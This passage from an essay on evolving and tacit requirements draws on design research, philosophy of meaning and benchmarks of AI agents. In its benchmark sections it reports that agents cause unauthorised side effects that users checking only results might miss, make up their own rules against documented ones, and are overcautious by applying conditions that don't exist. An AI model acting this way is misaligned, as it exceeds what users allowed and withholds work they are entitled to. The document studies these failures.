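Seven of the eight had trouble trying out an alternative without losing their context or cluttering the conversation. One said their chat looked "like a graveyard of half-finished ideas". Another was sometimes afraid to ask for changes to an answer that was 90 per cent right, in case the model ruined the rest. This can make it harder to infer a user's goal from a transcript. When the daughter stops asking for changes to her toast, she may have the toast she wants, or she may be afraid that another change would spoil a good second paragraph.

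The researchers then built CanvasConvo, which shows a conversation both as an ordinary chat and as a map with branches. Twenty-four people used it for five days in their own writing, programming, planning and study. They mostly used the chat to move forward and the map to go back and compare alternatives, although some found it hard to tell which earlier messages still affected the replies in a branch. The daughter could use a tool like this to develop a toast about the firm and another about the apprentices, and read them side by side. The researchers studied how people use the two views, so the results don't show whether people had a preference before they compared the branches.

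Conversation could also make a search too short. In the library, the daughter learned about the flood because the footnote was on the page she was reading. If she had asked an assistant when the firm was founded, it could have given her the correct year, and she might have put it in the toast and stopped looking.

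## Design problems and software requirements that change as solutions appear

In the library, the daughter's idea of the toast changed because of what she read. Designers and programmers can also change their idea of a job when they draw something or get half a program running and see that it has to do something nobody mentioned at the start.

In both trades, a *requirement* is a condition that the finished product has to meet. People call a requirement *emergent* if it turns up only during the work, whether the user had it all along or came to want it only when she saw a result. An assistant could in principle have found the requirement before starting only in the first case.

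### Two spaces that change each other

Poon and Maher (1997), in *Coevolution and Emergence in Design*, call it naive to assume that a design problem doesn't change. Engineering textbooks traditionally make this assumption when they describe design as a one-way process of analysing fixed requirements, putting together solutions and evaluating them.

The year before, Maher and Poon (1996) had set out an alternative in *Modeling Design Exploration as Co-Evolution*. Their model has a *problem space*, which contains requirements, and a *solution space*, which contains possible designs. Designers first use the requirements to search for a design. If they can't find a satisfactory one, they use the designs they have to look for better requirements, and then search again. The name *co-evolution* comes from biology, where two species can each adapt to changes in the other.

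Suppose the daughter asks a carpenter for a dining table that seats eight and fits her dining room. He draws an oval table on a plan of the room, and they notice that her father couldn't get his walking frame past the chairs. They add a requirement for a clear passage along one side, which rules out the oval table, so the carpenter draws a narrower one with a hinged leaf. When the daughter sees the hinge, she wonders whether the whole table could fold against the wall, so that her children could play in the room for the rest of the year. She now wants a table that folds away, and the carpenter starts a third drawing.

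Maher and her colleagues developed the model partly so that computers could do design work. They used *genetic algorithms*, programs that keep a population of candidate designs, combine the better ones and discard the rest. An ordinary genetic algorithm uses a fixed test to compare designs, but in the co-evolutionary version the test can change too.

A program that can change its requirements could succeed by choosing easy ones. Likewise, the carpenter could build a table for four and then decide that the problem was to seat four. The solution therefore has to fit a problem that the customer still wants solved.

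### Nine designers and a litter bin

The best-known evidence that people design this way comes from *Creativity in the design process* (Dorst and Cross, 2001). In the study, nine industrial designers had two and a half hours to produce a concept for a litter disposal system in a new Dutch train. All of them worked in consultancies and had five to twenty years' experience. They thought aloud as they worked, while two cameras recorded them. When they wanted to know something, they asked the experimenter, who gave them a sheet on that topic, such as a survey of passengers or an interview with the client.

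Several of the sheets mentioned newspapers. They made up 40 per cent of the bins' contents, and passengers also left them on the luggage racks. The cleaners complained about collecting them. The railway company wanted a greener image and was thinking about how to recycle its waste. Each of the nine designers came across most of these four facts, and all nine had the idea of collecting the newspapers separately.

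The idea changed how the designers saw the problem. They had started with a bin that had to hold litter and be easy to empty. Now they asked why anyone should put newspapers into a bin at all, if it was so much trouble to get them in, keep them there and take them out. They redefined the problem, checked the new version against their existing ideas and then modified those ideas. Their designs still differed a good deal. Some added a newspaper holder to the bin, while another put a rack on the end wall of each compartment.

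Dorst and Cross present this as co-evolution. The designers found some structure in the problem, used it to develop a solution and then used the solution to reinterpret the problem. That seems a fair description of how their thinking changed, but newspapers already made up 40 per cent of the litter before anyone drew anything. All nine designers thought the idea was original, but 21 students given the same assignment in earlier studies had also come up with it. Since all thirty reached the same idea from much the same information, it is more natural to say that they noticed something about the job than that they gave it a new aim.

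One designer, designer 3 in the study, did give the job a new aim. In the 26th minute, he considered getting rid of the bins and making a hole in the floor of the train. He asked whether this would be outside the assignment, and said he liked to manipulate assignments because they are often too narrow. Then it occurred to him that the train already had such a disposal system in its toilets. He was shocked to learn that they emptied straight onto the rails, and he decided to change that too. He began designing a container that would suck in litter and compress it.

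The facts about the toilets didn't make them part of the job. Another designer could have read the same sheet, been equally disgusted and gone back to designing the bins. Designer 3 seems to have understood that he couldn't decide alone whether to include the toilets, because after some sketching he asked to discuss his interpretation of the assignment with the railway company.

In the 20th minute, Designer 4 noticed that the brief referred to a litter "system", and he expanded the problem to include getting the litter off the train. Later he narrowed it by keeping the existing method of emptying the bins, and he dropped an idea for building the bin into a seat because he was short of time. So a designer can also change a problem because of a deadline, without having learned anything from a solution.

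Five design teachers, who were also practising designers, marked the results out of ten. They gave designers 3 and 4 the highest overall marks, averaging 6.6 and 7.0. This doesn't establish that designers do better if they reshape the brief, because there were only nine designers and all of them interpreted it in their own way. The client was a set of information sheets, so no one from the railway could tell designer 3 that they had asked for a bin and would deal with the toilets later. The study is good evidence that experienced designers don't treat a brief as fixed, but it doesn't show whether a client's own wishes change as the designs appear.

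### Counting the episodes in teams

People might behave differently in a laboratory, where they work alone and talk to themselves, than they do in design teams. Wiltschnig, Christensen and Ball (2013), in *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, found that episodes of co-evolution occurred regularly in collaborative design practice, with teams moving between problem and solution in various directions. The team leader often started an episode. During these episodes, teams also tended to use analogies and imagine how a design would work.

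*Revisiting Problem-Solution Co-Evolution in the Context of Team Conceptual Design Activity* (2020) reports that in the most common type of episode Wiltschnig and colleagues found, analysing the problem led to an attempt at a solution. The traditional textbook account of design would also lead us to expect this. The claim that designers keep going back and forth between problem and solution therefore has better support than the claim that their solutions regularly change the problem.

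The count of these episodes also depends on what the researchers treat as a change in the problem. The 2020 study used one category, "problem synthesis", for both identifying new requirements and breaking down the given problem. A team that splits "easy to empty" into "easy to open" and "easy to lift" has added to the problem space but hasn't necessarily learned anything about what the client wants.

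The term "co-evolution" has become looser as more people have used it. In his literature review *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)*, Crilly (2021) found that researchers use it for a range of distinct concepts. He also questions the distinction between problems and solutions and suggests defining them relative to each other. For instance, a newspaper rack is a solution for the designer worried about litter and a problem for the engineer who has to attach it to the wall.

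Crilly also connects co-evolution with *design fixation*, the tendency to stick too closely to an early idea. The newspaper study gives some reason to worry about this. Dorst and Cross observed that none of the designers could resist the reasoning that led to a separate place for newspapers. A separate place may have been the right answer, but once designers redefine a problem around their first good idea, that idea will look like a good solution to it.

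### Specifications that change during programming

Software engineers had been arguing about much the same thing since at least the early 1980s. The usual advice was to write a complete specification of what a program should do before deciding how the program should do it. In a short 1982 article, "On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation", William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued, for two reasons, that nobody can fully separate these steps.

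One reason a specification changes is that the available technology may not allow what it asks for. A specification might call for a stack, a pile of items from which the program always takes the last one added, without limiting how many items it can hold. If the programmer builds the stack from a fixed block of memory, it can hold only a limited number of items, and somebody has to add that limit to the specification.

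The other reason is that a choice about how to build the program may suggest something new for it to do. Suppose a programmer needs a search command for a text editor and uses an existing text-matching routine that happens to support wild cards, symbols that stand for any characters. Nobody had asked for wild cards, but since adding them would now take almost no extra work, the team may decide to offer them.

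Swartout and Balzer use both examples to argue against the same view, but the fixed block of memory leaves less choice. Anyone who uses it has to accept a limit, whereas the team could leave out the wild cards and still have a search command that does what the customer asked.

In "A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It" (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements argued that nobody ever develops software by deriving it step by step from a statement of requirements. Customers typically don't know exactly what they want and can't tell the developers everything they do know. Developers discover many of the relevant details only while building the program. They also make mistakes, and outside circumstances change.

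They advised writing the documents anyway, as though the process had been orderly. They compared this to mathematicians publishing a polished proof, which may look very different from the one they first found. Someone who joins the project later needs to understand the program as it now stands, and the history of wrong turns would mostly distract them.

This is sensible advice for newcomers to a project, but it makes the final requirements document poor evidence of what the customer originally intended. If it lists wild-card support as a requirement for the editor, a reader could easily conclude that the customer wanted it from the beginning. Suchman and Garfinkel warned about the same mistake of reading an earlier plan into a finished action.

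Barry Boehm, another software engineer, noted that users asked to specify a screen layout in advance often answer, "I'll know it when I see it." The obvious response is to show them a prototype. A user may then recognise a layout she already had in mind, or she may form her preference while looking at it. Rachel, the student in the search study, is an example of the first case, because she found her document by recognising one folder after another but had wanted that particular document from the start.

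Bashar Nuseibeh's 2001 *Twin Peaks* model gives developers a way to work under these conditions. He pictures the requirements and the architecture (the program's overall structure) as two mountains side by side. The team moves back and forth between them, adding detail to both. The model closely resembles Maher and Poon's two spaces, but Nuseibeh puts more emphasis on keeping separate descriptions of the problem and the solution, which lets a team change how the program works and still say what it is for.

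### Writing the requirements first

Many engineers still prefer to settle as much as possible before building starts, because changing a sentence in a requirements document is usually cheaper than changing a finished program. Boehm himself was a main source for this argument. In 2001 he and Victor Basili estimated that correcting a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as correcting it during the requirements and design stage. For small, non-critical systems, they put the figure closer to five. Written requirements also give testers something to test against and protect a customer who has agreed a fixed price.

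There is evidence that some requirements emerge late, but others can be written down on the first day. Hospital staff know before seeing a prototype that their software must not mix up two patients with the same name, and it would be reckless to wait for that requirement to emerge.

AI coding tools have revived the idea of writing requirements before code. In 2025, Amazon introduced Kiro, which turns a user's prompt into written requirements, a design and a list of tasks before it writes the code. GitHub released Spec Kit, which brings a similar procedure to other coding assistants. The approach is attractive because an assistant can write thousands of lines of code from one vague sentence, and most users would much rather check a page of requirements than the code.

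But fast coding also weakens the argument from cost. If a working version takes ten minutes, the user can look at three versions and choose. A page of requirements helps her only if it includes the important ones or she notices that they are missing. She can correct a wrong guess about a button's colour, but she may not notice that the page omits a rule she has never heard of.

### Real coding sessions

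In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They randomly sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' conversations with coding agents, which can read and edit a project's files and run its programs. Users sent about 17 messages per session on average.

Human annotators judged whether the opening instruction in each of the 100 sessions covered all the requirements that later proved necessary. In 56 sessions it didn't. For those sessions, the annotators went through the user's later messages, ignoring ones like "continue" and "yes", and judged whether the agent could reasonably have inferred each requirement before the user stated it. They decided it could have inferred 52.49 per cent of them.

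The paper's introduction describes these as requirements that the agent could have inferred from the project, but the annotators' instructions also let them count anything that had come up earlier in the session, including the results of the agent's own work and any errors. For example, an agent might write a program for importing customer records that crashes on a name with an accent, and the user then asks the agent to handle accents. The annotators could count this as inferable because the crash came before the request, even if there had been no accented name for the agent to find when it started. So we can't read the 52 per cent as the share that a careful agent would have found before doing any work.

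The annotators also knew what the user went on to ask for, and most things look more predictable in hindsight. The other 48 per cent or so doesn't measure newly formed wishes either, because some of those users may have known what they wanted from the beginning and not mentioned it, and others may have heard something from a colleague halfway through. With a sample of 100, the figure of 56 per cent also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Still, it seems safe to say that incomplete first instructions are common in this kind of work, and that users often have to spell out things the agent already had evidence for.

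### TiGanEval

To test whether agents can find such requirements themselves, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called TiGanEval. Their introductory example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment, but the logs show that payments that time out have usually gone through, and only the reply was lost. If the agent does exactly what the owner asked, the shop will charge some customers twice.

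Asking the owner what the logs show wouldn't help, because she doesn't know. The task fixes how the module has to treat these payments, just as the restaurant's rules fixed the date of the deposit for the birthday dinner.

The benchmark contains 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five true requirements, which a program can check. An agent can discover all of them from the project's code and records or by running experiments. The opening instruction never covers more than two of the five, and in 39 per cent of the tasks it covers none. The owner may also be mistaken about what is causing the problem. A team of AI agents drafted the tasks by starting from complete specifications and removing what the owner wouldn't know. Human experts then checked and repaired the drafts.

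A language model plays the owner. When an agent delivers work that breaks a requirement, the owner sees a consequence, such as a customer who has paid twice, and complains about it. She never learns the underlying rule or the agent's score. The agent can deliver up to four times. For comparison, each model also attempts the same task once with an instruction that states all five requirements.

A delivery succeeds only if it meets every requirement. Liu and colleagues write this as a product:

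*U* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ × *r*₄ × *r*₅

Each *r* is 1 if the delivery meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't, so one failure makes *U* equal to 0. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each of the eight frontier models succeeded.

| Model | Full instruction | Partial instruction, first delivery | Partial instruction, within four deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 |
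| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 |

On the first delivery, the models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. Some of that drop comes from the all-or-nothing measure. If the requirements are independent, an agent that meets each one 70 per cent of the time will meet all five only about 17 per cent of the time. When requirements are counted individually, the drop is 23 to 43 points. That is still large, and the all-or-nothing measure is reasonable for a shop that must not charge anyone twice.

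The models could infer some requirements that the owner had not stated. In a control condition, Liu and colleagues told them to carry out the owner's requests literally and infer nothing else. Models told instead to treat the owner's messages as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first delivery.

After that, they relied heavily on the owner's complaints. Depending on the model, they met 37 to 59 per cent of the requirements behind a complaint by the next delivery, but at most 18 per cent of the remaining unmet ones before the owner complained about them. They often fixed only the case she described. In one task, the owner reports that a program doesn't release its connection after reading a response. The program must also release the connection when the reading fails or somebody abandons it halfway. An agent that repairs and tests only the reported case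 will treat the work as finished, even though the other two may still fail.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts, including some by four smaller models that solved few or none of the tasks even with full instructions. They attributed 72 of the failures to mishandled evidence rather than a lack of information. In 25, the agent made up its own rule and stuck to it, although the project documented a different one. In 21, the agent never changed the code after running a test that printed the violation. In another 10, the agent followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it.

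The research tasks were harder for the models than the software tasks, and performance on them dropped more when requirements were left out. When an agent misses a software requirement, something often breaks visibly, but if it forgets a control group in a study, every program may still run without errors.

Liu and colleagues also gave three of the models a planning phase in which they could investigate but not edit. This modest version of writing the requirements first didn't help. GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate stayed the same, while Kimi-K3 fell from 14 successful tasks to 11 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 16 to 14. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. The owner didn't review the plan, so this isn't a test of tools like Kiro. But she would have struggled to spot the gaps, since by design she didn't know about most of the requirements.

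The high success rates with full instructions support the case for written requirements, provided somebody knows what to write. It is less certain how far the losses carry over to ordinary work. The tasks are artificial, and the owner is GPT-5.6-Terra, which is also one of the models under test. Real users can be more forthcoming and more confusing, and they can change their minds.

### Noticed late or newly wanted

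When an owner looks at a result and asks for something she hadn't asked for before, she may have just formed the requirement, or she may have already had it and only just noticed it. The two can feel the same to her, so the timing of her request doesn't show whether the requirement is new.

It is more useful to ask what the shop's owner would have said if she had seen the relevant facts before any work began. After looking at the logs, she would have agreed at once that the module must not charge people twice, and so would any other owner. Liu and colleagues build this into their tasks by telling the agent that designs a task to include only requirements that are necessary "for any reasonable owner of the project".

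The passage for the walking frame also meets this test. The father's frame was just as wide before the carpenter drew the table, and someone with a tape measure could have raised the matter without knowing the daughter's tastes. The folding table is different, because another customer with the same room, father and drawing might have preferred a solid oak table that never moves. Folding was an unformed choice. The daughter hadn't compared the two tables until she saw the hinge in the drawing, and she formed her preference then.

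Some cases fall in between. In one TiGanEval task, an owner called Marek wants a nightly check for unplanned changes to his company's computer settings. If a problem clears up and later returns, the check must list it as a new item. Another company might sensibly reopen the old item, but the records in Marek's project show that it uses new items, so an agent that ignored this would be wrong. The requirement depends on a convention that somebody chose earlier, and Marek could still change it after seeing the morning list. That would be a new decision, and the agent would have been right to follow the old convention until then.

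Liu and colleagues fix all five requirements in TiGanEval before the work starts, because otherwise they couldn't check whether an agent had found them. This makes the benchmark a good test of whether agents notice what a task requires. It doesn't cover users who come to want something new, which other work such as DiscoverLLM studies.

Agents therefore need to handle the two cases differently. Waiting for the owner's reaction is a bad way to find out about double charges, because some customers will have paid twice by then. But suppose the agent has fixed that, and customers whose payment times out now see a page asking them to wait while the shop checks it. The owner tries it, waits forty seconds and decides she would rather let people leave and send them an e-mail. The agent can learn from the logs how long the check takes and whether the shop has the customer's address, but not which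 page the owner prefers, because she had no preference until she tried one.

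## Assumptions people rely on without stating or considering them

The shop's owner had never thought about a checkout in Latin either, but she would reject one without needing to try it. If an agent delivered one, she would say the agent hadn't done the job, even though she never asked for English.

An assumption is tacit only if the user didn't consider it when she made the request and would treat a violation of it as a failure to do what she asked. The daughter's assumption that her father can get into the restaurant meets both conditions. The guest list isn't a tacit assumption, because she has been thinking about it for weeks. Nor is the quiet evening, because if the assistant booked the noisy room, she might be upset but couldn't claim that it hadn't organised a dinner.

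People's reactions after the event can be unfair, though. After a miserable evening, someone may decide that she had always objected to some detail of the restaurant, such as its carpet. It is safer to ask what she would have said beforehand. English judges use a similar test to decide whether a contract includes a term that nobody wrote down. In a 1939 case, Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an "officious bystander" suggesting the term during negotiations. If both sides would have testily replied "Oh, of course!", the term is part of the contract. The daughter would have said the same to a bystander who suggested avoiding stairs, but not to one who mentioned the deposit, which the task fixes and which would have been news to her.

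### A hamburger in a block of plastic

The standard philosophical example comes from John Searle's *Literal meaning* (1978). A diner orders a hamburger and says how he wants it cooked and what he wants on it. It arrives inside a cubic yard of solid plastic that he would need a jackhammer to break open. In another version, the hamburger is a mile wide and comes in through the wall. Nobody would say the restaurant had filled his order, but he hadn't mentioned or thought about plastic or width.

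Searle returned to the example in 1992, this time with a diner who orders a steak and fried potatoes. The diner takes for granted that the waiter won't deliver the steak to his house or stuff it into his pockets. Searle thought the number of possible misinterpretations was "strictly limitless".

He was arguing against the idea that a sentence has a literal meaning whatever the context. He argued that, in general, literal meaning determines what counts as carrying out an order only against a background of assumptions. "Cut the grass" and "cut the cake" both use "cut" literally, but someone who took a lawnmower to the father's birthday cake would have misunderstood. Other philosophers defend context-free meaning. They could say that the restaurant did what the diner's words required but ignored something else he wanted, which still leaves him with a hamburger he can't eat.

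### What happened when students broke the rules

In *Studies in the routine grounds of everyday activities*, Garfinkel (1964) had his students deliberately violate this kind of assumption. Some asked acquaintances to clarify ordinary remarks. When a woman mentioned that she'd had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant. She looked stunned, then replied angrily that a flat tyre is a flat tyre. When a man asked a student "How are you?", the student asked whether he meant health, finances or peace of mind. He went red and said he had only been trying to be polite.

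Other students spent between fifteen minutes and an hour at home behaving like lodgers. They were formal and courteous, and spoke only when spoken to. One asked his mother whether she minded if he had a snack. She pointed out that he had been eating snacks there for years without asking, and asked what had got into him. Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World* reports that things went back to normal once the students explained, but that most of the families were not amused, including one student's sister, who said, "We're not rats, you know."

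The students reported these reactions themselves, and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how often people react this strongly. But the reports do show that someone can violate an assumption by being too careful. Families don't write down that a son can open the fridge without asking. An assistant that checked every such detail with the daughter would probably get a similar reaction.

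Garfinkel also thought that every agreement has a tacit "et cetera" clause. When an unforeseen condition starts to matter, people treat it as something they had agreed to all along. In this way, the daughter's request comes to include step-free access once somebody proposes an upstairs room.

The clause is useful, but it can also include conditions that nobody was relying on. Suppose the bill comes to £900 and the daughter says, "Obviously I meant under £600." She may sincerely believe this, but if the bystander had suggested £600 at the start, she might have replied that she hadn't thought about it yet. Her complaint is therefore weaker evidence of a tacit assumption than an immediate "of course" at the start would have been.

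### Why nobody can finish the list

An assistant's job would be easier if someone wrote all these conditions down. Early AI researchers tried this for much simpler tasks and ran into two problems.

Nobody can list every condition that has to hold for an action to work. John McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*. He illustrated it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He imagined a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. When someone points out that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out either. If we exclude bridges, he suggests a helicopter. If we insist on the boat, he can object that it might leak or have no oars.

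The other is the *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program also needs premises about what an action leaves unchanged. To prove in logic that one person could telephone another, they had to add the premise that people who have a telephone still have it after looking up a number. With *m* facts and *n* actions, a program might need as many as *m* × *n* such premises. Thirty facts about the dinner and twenty actions would give up to 600, including the premise that ringing the restaurant doesn't change the father's age.

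Logicians have since found compact ways to state that facts stay the same unless something changes them. McCarthy proposed a similar default for qualifications, roughly that a program should assume nothing is in the way unless it has reason to think otherwise. This default rules out the bridge and the leaking boat, but it helps the daughter's father only if someone already knows that a staircase is in his way.

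More detail doesn't remove the difficulty. If the daughter adds "no stairs", the assistant may find a restaurant with a ground-floor dining room and toilets in the basement. If she writes "accessible in every normal respect", a reader will understand that this includes the toilets only if they already know what a man with a walking frame needs during a long dinner.

The assistant only has to notice what is wrong with the one restaurant it is about to book, which is much easier than listing everything that could be wrong with any restaurant. The daughter can spot such a problem in a second, even though she could never have written the full list.

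### Belief, skill or standard

If the daughter never thought about stairs, it isn't obvious what kind of thing her assumption was. It may have been an unexpressed belief. People believe many things they aren't thinking about; she presumably believed last Tuesday, for example, that her father is older than she is. If she also believed that he would be able to get into the restaurant, the assumption was one of the beliefs she held when she formed her plan. In that case, an assistant that books a ground-floor room has inferred something about her intention.

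This account fits the stairs example fairly well. The daughter knows that her father can't climb them and intends him to be at the dinner, so under Bratman's norm of strong consistency, her plan already ruled out an upstairs restaurant. The account is less plausible for the hamburger, because the diner would need separate beliefs about plastic, concrete and his pockets. Some philosophers therefore distinguish having a belief from being ready to form it when the question comes up. If the daughter was only ready to form such a belief, the assistant has worked out what follows from her plan and her knowledge, which is close to inferring an intention but not quite the same.

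Searle came to think that much of what people rely on isn't belief. As Beyer explains in *Meaning, Context, and Background*, Searle's view allows for background know-how as well as background assumptions. Searle used the term *Background* for abilities and habits that don't represent anything but make it possible to have beliefs and intentions. In his skiing example, a beginner follows the instruction to put her weight on the downhill ski. Searle thought an expert no longer needs the instruction, even unconsciously.

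On this account, the intention depends on the assumption but doesn't include it. When the daughter is out with her father, she slows down, heads for the ramp and chooses a table near the door, all without thinking. If she had visited the restaurant herself, she would have turned round at the foot of the stairs. That explains why she had nothing to add when the assistant asked whether there was anything else it should know. It also explains why handing over the job is risky, since she isn't there to use her skill. The account is less helpful in a dispute. If the entrance has one shallow step and the assistant thought her father would manage it, her habits alone don't settle who was right.

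The third possibility is that the assumption is a norm that applies to whoever does the job, whatever the user thinks. A restaurant that serves raw chicken has failed its customers even if none of them has heard of salmonella. Similarly, English law makes it a term of a shop's sale that the goods are of satisfactory quality, whether or not the buyer thought about it.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) traces to Ludwig Wittgenstein the related idea that rules don't contain their own meaning and that a community's interpretation determines what counts as following them. It cites research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

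If the assumption is a norm, it isn't part of the daughter's intention, and the assistant meets a standard instead of inferring what she wanted. A norm can explain why the assistant should check the stairs for a guest with a walking frame, because any competent event organiser would do so. But if her father can't relax with his back to a door, no professional standard covers where he should sit. She has given him the right chair for years without thinking about it, yet she would still call the wrong chair a mistake.

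None of the three accounts works for every case, and there is no reason to expect one to. The standards account fits the chicken, the skill account seems to fit the chair, and all three fit the stairs. The assistant should do the same thing in each case, but only the belief account clearly entitles it to tell the daughter that it inferred what she wanted.

### Obvious to only one of them

The officious bystander test is met only if both sides would say "of course", and often only one would. In many Chinese families a clock is a bad birthday present for an older person, because the phrase for giving a clock sounds like a phrase for attending someone's deathbed. A daughter from such a family wouldn't think to warn someone shopping for her, and a shopper unfamiliar with the custom might buy one. The custom is probably covered in a language model's training data, but the model may have no information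 about whether this family follows it.

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) contains 400 requests for advice from fictional people in over 80 regions. These people's options are limited in ways they don't mention. One is a PhD student in the United States who can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. She leaves out the ban because it is part of her daily life. A model that overlooks it may tell her to apply for an emergency visa, advice that relies on the model's own assumption that she can travel.

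To check that the messages were realistic, 57 people from 37 countries read examples from their own regions and said who they thought was writing. They recognised the situation in 94.5 per cent of 200 messages, so most of the messages contained enough clues for people who knew the place.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then graded the advice of 15 models, including its own, from 1 to 5. Every model scored lower on whether the person could follow its advice than on whether it had understood the situation, by 24 per cent on average. The gap was small for the strongest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, which scored 4.17 on the first and 4.41 on the second. The two scores measure different things, and the grader may be stricter about one of them, so the exact size of the gap means little. The safety scores are more worrying, because no model averaged above 3.1, even though some scored well over 4 for tone.

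Knowing about other people's circumstances isn't enough if the advice ignores them. Relying on norms alone has the same problem. "Report it to the police" meets a widely shared standard of good advice, but it could get a stateless person detained.

### Clues in the room

An assistant can sometimes find a tacit assumption without asking, by looking at what people have already done. In "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues considered a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Nobody has told it to avoid the vase, but people have been living in the room and the vase is still standing, which suggests that they have been walking round it.

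Their method works backwards from the present. For each guess about what people care about, it calculates how likely the room would be to end up as the robot finds it:

P(*s* | *θ*) = Σ P(*h* | *θ*)

Here *s* is the present state of the room and *θ* is the guess about people's preferences. The sum covers every history *h* that ends in *s*. If people who didn't care about the vase had a 10 per cent chance of breaking it each day, it would survive thirty days with a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If people who cared about it always avoided it, it would certainly survive. A vase still standing after thirty days is therefore about 24 times as likely if people care about it as if they don't.

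Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds where the robot knew how each action would change things. Real homes are less predictable, but the same reasoning applies. If the father's bed is in his former dining room and there is a new rail by the front door, an assistant with access to photographs could guess that stairs are a problem. It should be more careful about drawing conclusions from the parking fines on the hall table, because nobody intended to get them. The inference is strongest for things that people made an effort to create or keep.

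### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich describes how Opper, a company that provides access to AI models, put the question to 53 of them. Only five answered correctly every time. Opper also asked about 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent said "drive", so even the need to have the car there isn't obvious to everyone, at least in a quick survey.

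The failures depend heavily on how people ask. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried six kinds of prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials each. The model never answered the bare question correctly. Adding information about the user's car and where it was parked raised the success rate to 30 per cent, while adding an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result raised it to 85 per cent. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test on Sonnet 4.6. The instruction worked every time by itself, but when it was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, the success rate fell to 0 per cent with one and 30 per cent with the other.

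Models often fail to use knowledge they have. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that can't succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with numbers that could prompt a model to start calculating. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time. GLM-5.1 went along with the request in 86 per cent of the cases where it noticed the problem. Wu and colleagues chose requests that had already fooled a model, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would see such a mistake.

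Agents face a harder version of the problem, because they may have to look for the relevant facts. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so they can both listen to a podcast, with one earbud each. The agent should notice that the phone sends different sound to each ear and that the volume is skewed to the right. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. A common mistake was acting before checking the phone's settings. The test is deliberately hard, since it includes only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, and agents couldn't ask the user anything.

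The AirPods scenario also shows how hard it is to complete the list. It requires the agent to centre the left-right volume balance, but not to restore the old setting afterwards. Someone who hears badly in one ear might have chosen the original balance on purpose and would expect to get it back.

Agents also do things that nobody thought to forbid. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 frontier models caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2 per cent of runs on 201 simulated office tasks. The figure was 12.8 per cent among runs that achieved the user's goal, so a user who checked only the result could easily miss the side effects. *AM-Bench* (2026) found in its tests that agents rarely ask about constraints, so it advises users to state them before handing over a task. That is good advice for constraints the user has thought of, but the daughter had not thought of the stairs.

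### Assuming too much

A model can also pass these tests by being cautious about everything. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that "drive" is the right answer for someone who wants a clean car, but a model might give it without accounting for where the car is. We can check this by asking whether to walk to the same car wash to buy a gift card. A model that still recommends driving hadn't understood that the car needs to be there only if it is being washed.

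Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions on this principle. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the answer, because a couch is too heavy to carry. They scored each model by how much its choices changed:

*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

The first term is how often the model makes the cautious choice when the hidden condition applies, and the second is how often it does so when the condition has been removed. A model that is always cautious scores 1 − 1, or 0. Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice every time it was needed, but also 18 per cent of the time when it wasn't, and scored 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. The human raters scored 0.87, which is slightly inflated because their ratings also decided which questions to keep. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, at 0.88.

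All ten models applied conditions that didn't exist more often than they missed real ones. They still had trouble when something had to be physically present. Asked about crossing the street to have new tyres put on a car, they said "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average. Prompts that make models list preconditions or break down the goal helped very little, and only one of twelve planned comparisons showed a reliable improvement. Jo's instruction might not work any better, since he tried it only on a question where driving was the right answer.

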